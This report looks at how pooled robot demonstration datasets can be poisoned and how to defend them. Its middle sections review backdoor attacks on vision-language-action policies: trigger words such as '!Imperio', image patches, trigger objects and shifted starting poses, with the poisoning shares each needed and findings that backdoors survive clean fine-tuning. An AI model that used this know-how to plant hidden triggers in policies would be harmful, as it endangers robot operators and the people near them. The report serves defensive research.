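# Defending pooled robot demonstration datasets against poisoned and low-quality contributions

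## What a pooled robot dataset is and how a contribution can go wrong

A pooled robot dataset combines recordings of people operating robots, contributed by many laboratories, companies or volunteers, so that others can train a model on all of them. Roboticists pool recordings because they are scarce. Text and photographs are available on the web in enormous quantities, but every robot recording requires a robot and somebody's time. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) found that training on pooled data from many kinds of robot could produce better policies than training on one setup's data alone.

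The drawback of pooling is that the model learns from strangers. Some are careless, some misunderstand the task, and one of them may want the robot to misbehave. Organizers of crowdsourced labeling, in which paid or volunteer workers tag images and texts, and citizen science, in which members of the public collect or classify scientific observations, have long relied on contributors they cannot vouch for and have methods for doing so. Whether those methods work for robot data depends on what a robot recording contains, how a model learns from it, and how much the pool's maintainers know about the person who made it, which is often very little.

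### Demonstrations, behavior cloning and VLAs

A demonstration, or episode, is one recorded execution of a task. In this report's running example, taken from *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026), a small robot arm picks up a blue Lego brick and puts it on a black square. The operator moves a "leader" arm by hand, and a second arm copies the movement. One camera points down from about 60 centimeters above the workspace, and another is mounted on the robot's wrist. Each time step of the recording contains both images, six numbers for the current joint positions, and six more for the action, meaning the joint positions the arm should move to next. One written instruction, "Place the blue Lego on the black square", covers the whole episode. An episode lasts 15 seconds, or about 450 time steps at a typical 30 frames a second.

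A policy is the trained model that maps what the robot observes to what it does. The usual way to get one from demonstrations is behavior cloning, which is supervised learning with the operator's actions as the right answers. Write $o_{i,t}$ for the images and joint positions at step $t$ of demonstration $i$, $\ell_i$ for its instruction and $a_{i,t}$ for the recorded action. Behavior cloning then looks for the parameters $\theta$ under which the policy $\pi_\theta$ makes the recorded actions as probable as possible:

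$$\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log \pi_\theta\left(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,t}, \ell_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of demonstrations and $T_i$ is the length of the $i$-th. Every recorded step adds one term, and no part of the sum depends on who held the leader arm or whether the brick reached the square. Unless someone filters or reweights the data beforehand, a saboteur's step gets the same weight as an expert's.

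A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Its builders commonly start with a vision-language model, which already connects images with text, and train it further on demonstrations. Some VLAs follow the formula above more closely than others. The models that O'Neill and colleagues trained divide each dimension of the action into 256 bins and predict the bin, much as a language model predicts the next word. *SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025) uses flow matching instead. The network starts from random numbers and learns, with a squared-error loss, the direction that turns them into a short run of recorded actions. This loss also trains the policy to produce actions distributed like those in the data, although it is not the log-likelihood itself.

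*LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source robot learning library, points out that data from human operators have several modes, or clusters of different actions that people take in the same situation. Recent policies use generative models so that they can reproduce one cluster or another without blending them. This helps robots, but it also makes good demonstrations from the majority somewhat less likely to outweigh those of a bad contributor.

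### Who may contribute, and what anyone checks

The 2023 release of Open X-Embodiment, a collaboration of 21 institutions, combined 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into a pool of over a million trajectories (episodes) from 22 types of robot. A laboratory that wants to contribute fills in an enrollment form for each dataset. The form begins with legal terms. The dataset must already be public under a permissive commercial license, and the contributor must confirm having the institution's permission where necessary and must have obeyed the applicable laws. Questions about origin and metadata follow, so that users can later select, for example, all recordings from one make of arm or all those with a wrist camera.

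None of those terms concerns whether the robot did the task properly. The real safeguard is presumably reputation, since the contributors are known research groups that have put their names to the data. The pool also keeps its records by dataset, so a user who wants to know which student operated the arm in a given episode would have to ask the laboratory, which may not have kept a record.

*Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a pool for medical robots, requires more documentation. It combines 119 datasets from more than 50 institutions, totaling 780 hours and 125,815 episodes, though 489 of those hours come from one company, CMR Surgical. The team converted everything to one file format and attached a README with a fixed template to each dataset. The README covers the type of robot, whether a person or a program controlled it, how the contributor synchronized the data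 streams, and the operator's skill level, for example expert surgeon or machine-learning researcher.

That last entry is more than most pools have. But the contributor supplies only one description for the whole dataset, so if a surgeon and two graduate students took turns operating the robot, the same entry has to cover all three. Of the fields that Nelson and colleagues list, it comes closest to recording who operated the robot, but it does not identify individual operators.

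The third pool is open to anyone. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, maintains the LeRobot library, which Cadene and colleagues describe. The parts for a compatible arm cost about €225. A single command records a set of episodes and uploads them to the company's public site, the Hub, according to *LeRobotDataset v3.0*, Hugging Face's documentation of the file format. By September 2025, more than 2,200 contributors had shared over 16,000 datasets in this format, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports tens of thousands of community datasets as of October 2026.

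Before publication, the LeRobot team reviews the repository structure, format, documentation and metadata of partners who coordinate a launch with it, according to *Releasing physical AI data & models with LeRobot and Hugging Face* (Palma, Bartnik and van Strien, 2026). Ordinary uploaders just run the upload command. *LeRobot Community Datasets* (Hugging Face, 2025) offers them a voluntary checklist, which is sensible advice for someone who wants to record good data: two camera views, steady video, stable light, no human limbs in the frame, and a clear instruction of 25 to 50 characters.

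Whoever trains on the uploads has to check them. Shukor and colleagues selected 481 community datasets, containing 22,900 episodes, based on robot type, number of episodes, overall data quality and frame coverage. They then used a vision-language model to rewrite the instructions and mapped the cameras to standard views by hand. Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoAct2*, selected 38,059 episodes in 1,222 datasets from 377 users and described their filter in more detail. They threw out files with missing fields or corrupt values, removed datasets that looked like evaluation runs, and checked licenses. Finally, they computed an automatic quality score for three sampled episodes from each dataset and kept the dataset if the mean cleared a threshold based on datasets that people had audited and found good.

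The average dataset in that selection has about 31 episodes, so scoring three leaves roughly nine in ten unscored. That is reasonable if a dataset is uniformly good or bad, but it doesn't help much if somebody has hidden a few bad episodes among good ones. Rewriting the instructions might happen to protect against an attacker better than the quality score does. A model that describes the frames could well drop a nonsense word that someone had planted as a signal. But in both projects the model also received the original instruction and could copy the word, and rewriting text doesn't remove a signal in the images.

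The metadata that Hugging Face documents for the format include feature names, frame rates, statistics, task descriptions and episode lengths, but no field for the operator, so the account name has to stand in. A school class that shares an account therefore looks like one contributor, and a person with two accounts looks like two. However, Palma and colleagues note that a dataset's owner can turn on gated access to see who downloads it.

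Formal standards are only starting to appear. China's first quality standard for such datasets took effect on 1 November 2026. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) lists security among the standard's eight dimensions, along with completeness, consistency and authenticity.

### Noise, structural errors and poison

Most defects in contributed demonstrations are noise, meaning unintended low quality. In the Lego task, the operator's hand may shake, the arm may hover over the brick while the operator thinks, or the recording may stop before the brick is down. Hugging Face found episodes of a single frame, indexes that still listed deleted data files, and instructions such as "Hold", "Up" or "task desc". The camera name "images.laptop" meant a view of the whole scene in some datasets and a view from the gripper in others. *AXIS* (2026), which describes a system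 for collecting demonstrations from a community over the web, also lists jitter, stalls and wrong success labels. Professionals produce noisy data too. Fang and colleagues report that a substantial fraction of the episodes in DROID, a large dataset from research laboratories, contain idle stretches, failed attempts or repetitive instructions.

A structural error is a wrong action at a decisive moment. For example, the operator carries the brick halfway and lets go, perhaps mistaking another mark on the table for the target. The motion can be perfectly smooth, so it would score perfectly on a measure of shakiness. Such errors need not involve carelessness. Nelson and colleagues mention that surgical robots have a clutch, and that using it invalidates parts of the recorded motion. If a laboratory forgets to mark those parts, every operator on that machine, however skilled, contributes the same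 wrong data.

Poisoned episodes are demonstrations that someone has altered or recorded to plant a backdoor, a learned link between a trigger and behavior the attacker chose. The trigger may be a word, an object, a mark in the image or a state of the robot. Bühler and Schutera put the made-up word "!Imperio" in front of the Lego instruction and replaced every action in the episode with one fixed pose. The intended result is a policy that places bricks normally unless the instruction contains that word.

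Why the first kind of fault is so much more forgiving than the other two takes only a little arithmetic. Suppose $n$ people demonstrate the placement from the same starting view, the right release point is $a^*$, and each of them records $a^* + \varepsilon_i$, where the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent, have mean zero (they fall to either side equally) and have standard deviation $\sigma$. If the policy predicts a bell curve of fixed width around a single point, maximizing the log-likelihood is the same as minimizing squared error, and the best point is the average of the recordings:

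$$\hat a = a^* + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i$$

The typical error of this average is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With a shake of 1 centimeter, the policy is off by about 1 millimeter after 100 demonstrations and about 0.1 millimeters after 10,000 demonstrations.

Now suppose a share $q$ of the demonstrators release the brick a distance $b$ short of the square, always on the same side. The average moves to $a^* - qb$. If one in ten lets go 10 centimeters early, the policy aims 1 centimeter short, whether the pool holds 100 demonstrations or 10,000. More data with the same share of early releases only reduces the random variation around that wrong point.

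Current VLAs mostly do not average like this, because their designers wanted them to keep separate clusters separate. A policy that reproduces the distribution of its data will scatter a little around the right point if the demonstrations are shaky. If the data contain the structural error, it will place nine out of ten bricks correctly and drop the remaining one 10 centimeters short, repeating the error about as often as it occurs in the data.

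The arithmetic also shows that some ordinary noise is harmful. Hesitation does not have mean zero, because the recorded action during a pause is "stay where you are" and no other operator makes up for it by moving twice as fast. If enough demonstrations pause above the brick, the policy learns to pause there too. Fang and colleagues cut idle stretches out of DROID before training, presumably for this reason. Wrong instructions do not cancel out either. Even mean-zero noise averages away only where many demonstrations pass through similar situations, and in a pool with thousands of different kitchens and tables they often do not.

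Poisoning exploits the fact that the policy learns actions *given* the observation and the instruction, which is what the vertical bar in the objective means. The clean demonstrations determine what the policy does for instructions without "!Imperio". Only the attacker's episodes contain instructions with it, so for those instructions the share $q$ is close to 1 even when the poisoning rate, the attacker's share of the whole pool, is one in a hundred. This is an idealization, since a neural network treats similar inputs similarly and the clean Lego episodes will affect what it does on triggered ones to some extent. The number of poisoned episodes an attacker needs must therefore be found by experiment; in Bühler and Schutera's, three beside 320 clean ones were enough. The idealization is still right that collecting more clean data is a weak remedy, and that clean-task success, how often the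 policy completes its task with no trigger present, can stay high despite the poisoning.

The attacker to worry about in a pool can submit episodes but cannot control training. They choose the images, joint positions, actions and instruction in each episode they submit, and may use more than one account. They don't need a robot, since Bühler and Schutera made their poisoned episodes by editing clean ones. They have read the public documentation and can probably guess which kind of model people will train. They cannot change the training code, the loss, the finished weights, the filter or anyone else's recordings, and they do not decide how much weight their data get in the mixture. They also need the trigger to appear in front of the deployed robot, either because they put it there or by chance. Many published backdoor attacks on other kinds of model assume the attacker also controls training,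 so their results are weaker evidence about pools.

### Why a demonstration is not a label

Many of the statistical methods used in crowdsourcing rely on several people answering the same question, which has one right answer. For example, if five people look at the same photograph of the table and four say the brick is on the square while one says it isn't, that is some evidence about the brick. After a few hundred photographs, the answers are also evidence about how reliable the dissenter is. Demonstrations tend to lack both a shared question and a single right answer.

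The overlap fails first, because two operators hardly ever answer the same question. In the Lego task the brick starts in a random position every time, so they rarely begin from the same view. Resetting the scene exactly would help only for a moment, because each action changes what comes next. If one operator swings the arm slightly left in the first second and another swings it right, from then on they have different images, different joint positions and different decisions to make.

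There is also more than one right way to do a task. The gripper can approach the brick from either side, close early or late, and recover from a near miss in different ways, and *AXIS* reports all three kinds of variation among its operators. In surgery, the right action is even harder to identify. Nelson and colleagues write that the next action in a clinical procedure is often unclear from an image, since it depends on what happened before, the patient's history and the surgeon's preferences. Two experts may disagree and both be right, so a method that treats disagreement as a sign of unreliability would mark down an operator with an unusual but excellent approach from the left. Averaging demonstrations can also fail, because the average of a good approach from the left and a good one from the right may run straight into the brick.

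The same recorded action can produce very different motions on two robots, a complication that labeling does not have. O'Neill and colleagues reduced every robot's actions to seven numbers for the gripper's position, orientation and opening. They did not align the coordinate frames, and the numbers represent positions in some datasets and velocities in others. Operators whose recorded actions match exactly may therefore have done different things.

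We can get the overlap back by asking people about the recordings instead of working from the motions. Several viewers can watch the same episode and say whether the brick ended up on the square, whether the gripper let go too early, and whether the instruction fits. Their answers are labels, so the methods for labels apply to them. The community data that Fang and colleagues selected run to about 184 hours, so having three viewers watch every episode at normal speed would take about 550 hours. A company or a well-organized group of volunteers could manage that, though the pool has grown a good deal since.

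## How a trigger gets into a policy through demonstrations

A backdoor has to meet two conditions at once. When the trigger is absent, the policy must act as it would have if nobody had touched the data. When the trigger is present, the policy must do what the attacker chose. Write $x$ for an ordinary observation with its instruction, $\tau(x)$ for the same input with the trigger added, $a^\dagger$ for the attacker's action, and $\pi_{\text{clean}}$ for the policy that the same training would have produced without the attacker. The conditions are then

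$$\pi_\theta(x) \approx \pi_{\text{clean}}(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi_\theta(\tau(x)) \approx a^\dagger$$

An attacker who can only submit episodes gets both from the ordinary behavior-cloning objective. The sum over recorded steps simply splits into one part for the clean data $\mathcal{D}_c$ and one for the poisoned data $\mathcal{D}_p$:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(x,a)\in\mathcal{D}_c}\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\;+\sum_{(\tau(x),a^\dagger)\in\mathcal{D}_p}\log\pi_\theta(a^\dagger\mid\tau(x))$$

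*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes this as learning two tasks jointly. The person who runs the training unknowingly trains the trigger into the policy.

Researchers check the first condition by measuring clean-task success. Their measures for the second are hard to compare, because some count every triggered trial in which the robot fails its task, while others count only trials in which it completes a different task chosen by the attacker, which is much harder to cause. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both for GoBA, an earlier attack that uses an object as its trigger. On one set of simulated tasks, the object made the robot fail 94% of the time, but the robot carried out the attacker's task only 36% of the time. Failure counts also need a control, because robots fail on their own and an unfamiliar word or object can confuse an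 unpoisoned policy.

### Three poisoned episodes in the Lego task

The experiment Bühler and Schutera published in July 2026 comes closest to what a contributor to a community pool could do. They used a cheap arm, the LeRobot tools and an open model, smolVLA. An operator who already knew the hardware recorded 400 episodes of the Lego task. Bühler and Schutera held back 80 and trained smolVLA on the other 320 for 100,000 steps. They then trained three copies of that model for another 40,000 steps each, one on the 320 clean episodes alone, one with a single poisoned episode added, and one with three added (a poisoning rate of 0.9%).

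Each model then ran 120 trials on the real arm. The three prompts were each used ten times without the trigger word "!Imperio" and ten times with it in each of three positions (front, middle and end), giving 30 trials without the trigger and 90 with it. A trial counted as a success if the brick was on the square within 30 seconds.

When the instruction contained the trigger word, the unpoisoned model succeeded in 27.8% of trials, the model trained with one poisoned episode succeeded in 6.7%, and the model trained with three never succeeded. Without the word, all three models succeeded in about 50% of trials. The poisoned episodes had the word only at the front of the instruction, but the backdoor worked wherever the word appeared. The model trained with one poisoned episode succeeded in 10% of trials with the word at the front, 3% with it in the middle and 7% with it at the end. The model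 trained with three failed every trial in all three positions.

The two poisoned models failed in different ways. Bühler and Schutera also compared each model's predicted joint angles with the operator's on the 80 held-out episodes, scoring the match from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The model trained with one poisoned episode scored 0.94 with or without the trigger word, so under the trigger the robot still moved roughly toward the brick, but it rarely finished the task. With three poisoned episodes, the score under the trigger word dropped to 0.17, and the robot went to the planted pose and stayed there.

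The odd word alone cut the unpoisoned model's success rate from 50% to 27.8%, so the fair baseline for judging one poisoned episode is 27.8%. Given the odd word, the model trained with that episode succeeded in 6 of 90 trials (6.7%), compared with 25 of 90 for the unpoisoned model. That gap is too large to blame on luck in the trials, but Bühler and Schutera trained only one model per condition, and two training runs on identical data can also differ. The result for three episodes is much firmer, because a chance difference between runs would not send the arm to the one pose the attacker picked.

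Thirty trials are too few to rule out a modest decline in clean-task success. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so a real decline of ten points could easily go unnoticed. A big decline is unlikely, though, because the score on the held-out episodes stayed steady.

The study also covers just one task, one trigger word, one model and one type of arm, and the attacker's only aim was to stop the robot from working. The poisoned episodes came from the victim's own recordings, with the same table, brick and cameras, which an outside contributor to a pool would not normally have. The images in these episodes froze on the first frame for the full 15 seconds, so anyone who played one would probably have noticed that nothing moved. Backdoors can be less conspicuous, as other attacks demonstrate.

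### Triggers in the image, the scene and the robot's pose

An attacker can plant a trigger without recording a wrong action. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated racing car with five possible actions, such as accelerating, braking or turning left. A trained program supplied the demonstrations. Kalra and colleagues added a tiny red square to the corner of some images in which the program accelerated, without changing any actions. The policy learned to associate the square with accelerating.

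The attack added a square to 5% of the acceleration images, or 2.31% of the whole dataset. When the square appeared at test time, the policy accelerated in 96% of cases, compared with 31% without it. The policy's average driving score was 839, close to the 841 of a clean policy. A fainter patch of random noise worked 80% of the time.

The damage depended heavily on when the attacker activated the trigger. Kalra and colleagues allowed 100 activations per drive. Activating it at random moments lowered the average score only from 833 to 795. When the attacker instead chose moments in which the policy was very confident in an action other than accelerating, the average fell to about −4,700, because accelerating hard in a sharp bend sends the car off the road.

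The Lego equivalent would be a mark that is visible only while an honest operator opens the gripper. The motion is good and the brick lands on its target, so a reviewer who judges only the actions would find nothing wrong. However, such an attack can only trigger actions that demonstrators already perform, and in this experiment the attacker inserted the trigger square directly into the policy's input image. The network was also small and the car had few choices, so the 2.31% is weak evidence of what an attack on a VLA would need.

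Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used physical objects common in workshops as triggers in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*. They tested two commercial arms, a FANUC and an xArm, on sorting screws by color and collecting parts from a table. In the poisoned episodes, an extra object sat at the edge of the workspace and the robot released its load while lifting it. The rest of the motion matched the operator's recording.

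Five poisoned episodes made up 10% of the data. The attack worked in 8 to 10 of 10 trials with the trigger object in view, depending on the arm and task, and the robot completed its task in 8 to 10 of 10 trials without the object. Each combination of arm and task had only ten trials, but the results were similar across all four. The planted behavior is nearly identical to the structural error of letting go of the brick halfway. A reviewer who found one of these episodes would reasonably take it for a clumsy operator's mistake, unless they noticed that the same object was on the table in all five.

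The trigger can also be a slight shift in the arm's starting pose, which adds no extra object to the camera footage. To test this, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, recorded 100 episodes for each of five tasks on an SO-101, the same arm as in the Lego study, and poisoned 10% of them. Across five kinds of policy, the shifted pose led to failure in roughly 90% to 98% of trials, while clean-task success fell by less than four percentage points. An auditor watching the videos would see an arm start from a slightly different position, as also happens in honest operators' demonstrations.

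The paper's table lists no trials of the unpoisoned policies from the shifted pose, so it lacks the control that made the Lego study interpretable. This matters for the simulation results on long tasks, where two of the poisoned policies failed in 52% and 54% of clean trials, but the reported attack success rates were only 46% and 43%. Either the trigger had no effect there or the measure excludes ordinary failures. The main finding probably still holds, because failure rates with the trigger were high on the real arm, and most of those policies completed the clean task in well over 80% of trials.

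Guo and colleagues also found that when the poisoned episodes contained random wrong actions, the attack on smolVLA worked only about 68% to 76% of the time and clean-task success fell noticeably. A consistent kind of wrong action worked better. Effective poisoned episodes may therefore resemble one another, and a filter could look for that similarity if it has several of them to compare.

They also suggest that a dataset's owner could plant such a pose as a watermark and later test whether someone's model had trained on the data. A hidden trigger in a contribution therefore does not prove intent to harm, although anyone who trains on it might reasonably want to know about it.

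All these attacks are designed to make the robot fail or make a single wrong movement. Li and colleagues' BackdoorVLA is designed to make it complete a different task. The trigger combines a made-up phrase in the instruction with an object in the scene, and the poisoned episodes show the robot carrying out the attacker's entire task. With 4% poisoning, the robot completed that task in an average of 58.4% of triggered trials across three VLAs and four sets of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated tabletop benchmark. A real Franka arm completed the attacker's task in 50% of triggered trials and its intended task in 60% of clean ones.

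The phrase was a more effective trigger by itself (66.7%) than the object by itself (46.2%) or the two together. Words seem to be easy triggers to learn, perhaps because a token that occurs nowhere else stands out more than an object among other objects. Rewriting the instructions might remove a strange phrase, but it helps less if the trigger is an ordinary word. Li and colleagues also re-ran an earlier attack, TabVLA, using "carefully" as the trigger, a word an innocent user might well say. In simulation, the attack froze the robot about 95% of the time.

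### What the attacker has to control

A contributor could attempt any of the attacks described so far with data alone, but the trigger must also appear while the robot is running, which can be harder to arrange. A trigger word has to be in the instruction, which is easy if strangers can talk to the robot and difficult if its owner types every command. A trigger object has to be in view, and a mark inserted straight into the image requires access to the camera feed. For the starting pose, Guo and colleagues assume an attacker who services the arm and can set its joints, so one person, or two working together, would need access to both the dataset and the robot. Common words and workshop objects will eventually appear without an accomplice, but the attacker can't control when.

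Other studies also give the attacker control over training, so their success rates overstate what someone who only contributes data can achieve. In the clearest case, *BadVLA* (2025), the attacker is an outside company that a customer pays to train a VLA. The company uses a special loss to make the vision part of the model represent triggered images very differently from clean ones, then freezes that part and trains the rest on clean data. In simulation, attack success on OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, ranged from 91.5% to 100%, and clean-task success fell by at most five percentage points.

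*BadVLA* also tested plain data poisoning for comparison, but the resulting policies completed no tasks, with or without the trigger. Later studies contradict the implication that contributors are harmless. The attack probably failed because it paired the trigger with random actions, which Guo and colleagues also found to be a poor choice. A policy that cannot do its clean task either has most likely just failed to train properly, so this result is weak evidence about backdoors.

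In the November 2026 method by Huang and colleagues, the attacker tunes the look, size and position of the trigger object to suit the weights of the model under attack. The attacker then trains on clean and poisoned episodes with two separate adapters, which are small sets of added weights, so that training on the many clean episodes cannot overwrite what the model learns from the few poisoned ones. With 1% poisoning, robots completed the attacker's task in 78% of triggered trials, averaged over four vision-language-action models (VLAs) and four sets of simulated tasks. On a real arm, with 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks, the robot completed the attacker's task in 57.5% of triggered trials and failed its own task in 90%.

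Only someone who runs the training can separate the adapters, but anyone can download an open model and tune an object against it. On one set of tasks, the tuned object reached 68.8% with a single adapter and mixed data, while an ordinary object reached only 20.4% with the full special training. Most of the gain therefore came from tuning the object, which a contributor could do more easily. I would not expect a contributor to reach 68.8%, however, because the single-adapter run may still have included extra loss terms for the poisoned episodes, and it started from a model that had already been trained on the clean tasks.

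Huang and colleagues' own comparisons are the better guide to data poisoning at 1%. They ran GoBA and BackdoorVLA with the same number of poisoned episodes and ordinary mixed training. Averaged over each VLA's tasks, the robot completed the attacker's task in only 8% to 18% of triggered trials, but it failed its own task in 70% to 94%. Unpoisoned models failed in 6% to 32% of trials with the trigger object present. The robot nearly always reached for the trigger object but then failed at a later stage, such as letting go of it or setting it down. A contributor with 1% of the data can probably make a robot fail its task on command, but would struggle to make it complete a different one. Clean-task success was also 4 to 16 percentage points below published figures for unpoisoned models, though differences in the test protocol may explain part of that.

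People who download a policy trained on pooled data often train it further on their own clean data, but this does not reliably remove a backdoor. In Zhang and colleagues' sorting task, the attack still worked in three or four of five trials after further training on clean demonstrations. The success rate of Huang and colleagues' backdoor fell only from 86.4% to 73.4% after 5,000 more training steps on clean data. Both tests kept the original tasks, so they don't show whether a backdoor would survive further training with a different robot in a different environment.

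### Number or share

A pool's maintainers would like to know whether an attacker needs a certain number of poisoned episodes or a certain share of the pool. If the share matters, a pool becomes safer as it grows. If the number matters, growth is no protection. The experiments so far cannot tell these apart, because their datasets are all small:

| Study | Training episodes | Poisoned | Share | Result with the trigger |
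|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera | 323 | 3 | 0.9% | Failed all 90 trials |
| Huang and colleagues, plain data poisoning of one VLA | 500 | 5 | 1% | Failed 87–94%; did the attacker's task in 8–15% |
| Li and colleagues | about 500 per task set | about 20 | 4% | Did the attacker's task in 58% |
| Zhang and colleagues | about 50 per task | 5 | 10% | Attack worked in 36 of 40 trials |
| Guo and colleagues | 100 per task | about 10 | 10% | Failed about 90–98% |

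Every attack in the table used between three and about twenty poisoned episodes. Researchers who varied the poisoning rate kept the dataset size fixed, so the number and share of poisoned episodes rose together. For BackdoorVLA on OpenVLA, raising the rate from 2% to 4% increased average success from 61% to 75%, and raising it further to 10% added almost nothing.

The kind of trigger appears to matter at least as much as the amount of poisoning. On smolVLA, Guo and colleagues needed about 10% poisoning to get a success rate above 90% with a slightly shifted pose, but less than 1% with a nonsense word. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, re-ran four earlier attacks on smolVLA and report that the two with 2% poisoning failed to implant a backdoor.

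The main evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters, rather than their share of the dataset, comes from language models. Souly and colleagues (2025), as quoted by Bühler and Schutera, found that "250 poison samples can reliably poison models between 600M and 13B parameters". If robot pools behave the same way, a few episodes might be enough however large the pool is. If an attacker instead needs the 0.9% share from the Lego study, poisoning the 22,900 community episodes used to train smolVLA would take about 230 episodes, by Bühler and Schutera's rounded estimate.

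Even 230 bad episodes are not many. The 377 users in Fang and colleagues' selection contributed about 100 episodes each on average, so four typical users, or one who contributed about four times the average, could supply 1% of it. In Open X-Embodiment, the average dataset makes up more than 1% of the pool. But the share matters a lot to auditors who sample at random, because they are far more likely to find one of 230 bad episodes than one of three.

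There is a reason to think that the answer depends on how people train. Suppose a pool has $N$ recorded steps, $m$ of them poisoned, and training draws $K$ batches of $B$ steps at random. The expected number of times the model sees a poisoned step is

$$K B \cdot \frac{m}{N}$$

If the trainer keeps $K$ and $B$ fixed while the pool grows, $KBm/N$ shrinks along with the share $m/N$. If the trainer instead lengthens training to make $E$ passes over the data, then $KB = EN$ and the expression becomes $Em$, which for a given $E$ depends only on the number $m$. Developers of language models usually train longer on larger collections of text. Someone with a robot pool might do the same, or might fix the number of steps and give some datasets more weight than others. In the second case, a poisoned dataset's influence depends on a weight its contributor didn't choose.

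A policy may see a poisoned step often and still not learn the backdoor, because training on clean data can work against it. When Huang and colleagues analyzed ordinary mixed training at a 1% poisoning rate, the updates from clean and poisoned data conflicted 68% of the time. Li and colleagues found that BackdoorVLA's success rose and then declined during training, and they suspect that the clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. Both findings suggest that adding clean data might help somewhat, even if the number of poisoned episodes stays the same.

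Variety could also hinder the attacker. BackdoorVLA reached only 28% success on the most diverse set of LIBERO tasks, and attributes this to poisoned episodes that covered too few of the variations. A real pool varies far more, with different arms, cameras, rooms and instructions, and the attacker's episodes may all come from one table. A nonsense word probably transfers to new scenes better than an object or a pose does, but none of these studies planted a trigger on one robot and tested it on another.

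*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) says that weaknesses in the supply of demonstrations have no direct counterpart in text-only language models. This seems too strong, since language models also learn from unvetted web pages, but it is a fair warning against applying the figure of 250 poisoned texts to robotics. A poisoned text is one sample, while the three poisoned episodes in the Lego study, at about 450 steps each, contain about 1,350 examples of the trigger.

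An experiment could settle this by keeping the three poisoned episodes and increasing the clean ones from 320 to 3,200 and then 32,000, once with a fixed number of training steps and once with a fixed number of passes over the data. Bühler and Schutera call the effect at the scale of the community pool an open question.

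## Estimating how reliable each contributor is

Watching every episode in a large pool takes a lot of work, and three poisoned ones can be enough to plant a backdoor, so a pool's maintainers want to know whose episodes to check more closely. Researchers have studied the same problem for labels since the 1970s. Their main tool is the reliability model, which infers each person's accuracy from who agrees with whom, without using any known answers. Checking people against known answers is more direct, but somebody has to prepare those answers first.

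### Dawid and Skene's model

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known reliability model in 1979. *Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes it for questions with two possible answers, which suits the Lego task well. Suppose several reviewers watch recordings of the task and say whether each episode failed or succeeded. The true outcomes are unknown, and so is the share of episodes that failed, $p$. Each reviewer $k$ has an error table with two free entries: $\alpha_k$, the chance of saying "failed" when the episode failed, and $\beta_k$, the chance of saying "succeeded" when it succeeded.

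The model finds all of these by alternating between two steps, a procedure called expectation-maximization (EM). The first step treats the error tables as correct and uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability $r_m$ that episode $m$ failed. With $x_{km}=1$ if reviewer $k$ said "failed" and 0 otherwise,

$$r_m=\frac{p\,A_m}{p\,A_m+(1-p)\,B_m},\qquad A_m=\prod_k \alpha_k^{x_{km}}(1-\alpha_k)^{1-x_{km}},\qquad B_m=\prod_k \beta_k^{1-x_{km}}(1-\beta_k)^{x_{km}}$$

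$A_m$ is the probability of getting exactly these answers if the episode failed, and $B_m$ is the same for a success.

For example, suppose three reviewers are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, and half of all episodes fail. The first reviewer says an episode failed and the other two say it succeeded. A failure would produce those answers with probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and a success with probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability of failure is therefore 0.144 / 0.180 = 0.8, although the majority said "succeeded".

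The second step treats the probabilities as correct and recomputes the error tables from them:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\sum_m r_m x_{km}}{\sum_m r_m},\qquad \beta_k=\frac{\sum_m (1-r_m)(1-x_{km})}{\sum_m (1-r_m)},\qquad p=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m r_m$$

where $M$ is the number of episodes and each reviewer's sums cover only the episodes that reviewer watched. In the example, the first reviewer gets credit for 0.8 of a correct answer and blame for 0.2 of a wrong one, and the other two get the reverse. The program then returns to the first step with the new tables and continues until the numbers settle. It needs some starting guess, and the share of reviewers who said "failed" is a common one.

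It may seem suspicious that this works at all, since the accuracies in the example were given and in practice nobody knows them. It works because accurate people agree with each other more often than inaccurate people do. Write $c_k = 2a_k-1$ for the edge over coin-flipping of a reviewer with accuracy $a_k$, so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. If half the episodes fail and the reviewers err independently, two of them agree with probability $(1+c_jc_k)/2$. The three reviewers above have edges of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The first agrees with each of the others on 58% of episodes, and those two agree with each other on only 52%. From these percentages alone we can recover the first reviewer's edge:

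$$c_1=\sqrt{\frac{(c_1c_2)(c_1c_3)}{c_2c_3}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.16\times 0.16}{0.04}}=0.8$$

Two reviewers would give only one agreement percentage, which isn't enough to estimate both of their accuracies. The estimate also takes more episodes when reviewers are weak. After 600 shared episodes, each percentage still has a standard error of about two points, so 52% agreement is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing. If the two weaker reviewers were each right 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of episodes, and 600 would be plenty.

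### What the model needs, and where a pool can supply it

The calculation requires several people to answer the same question. Demonstrations rarely meet this requirement, but reviewers' labels on episodes can. If at least three reviewers label each episode, Dawid and Skene's model applies to their labels unchanged.

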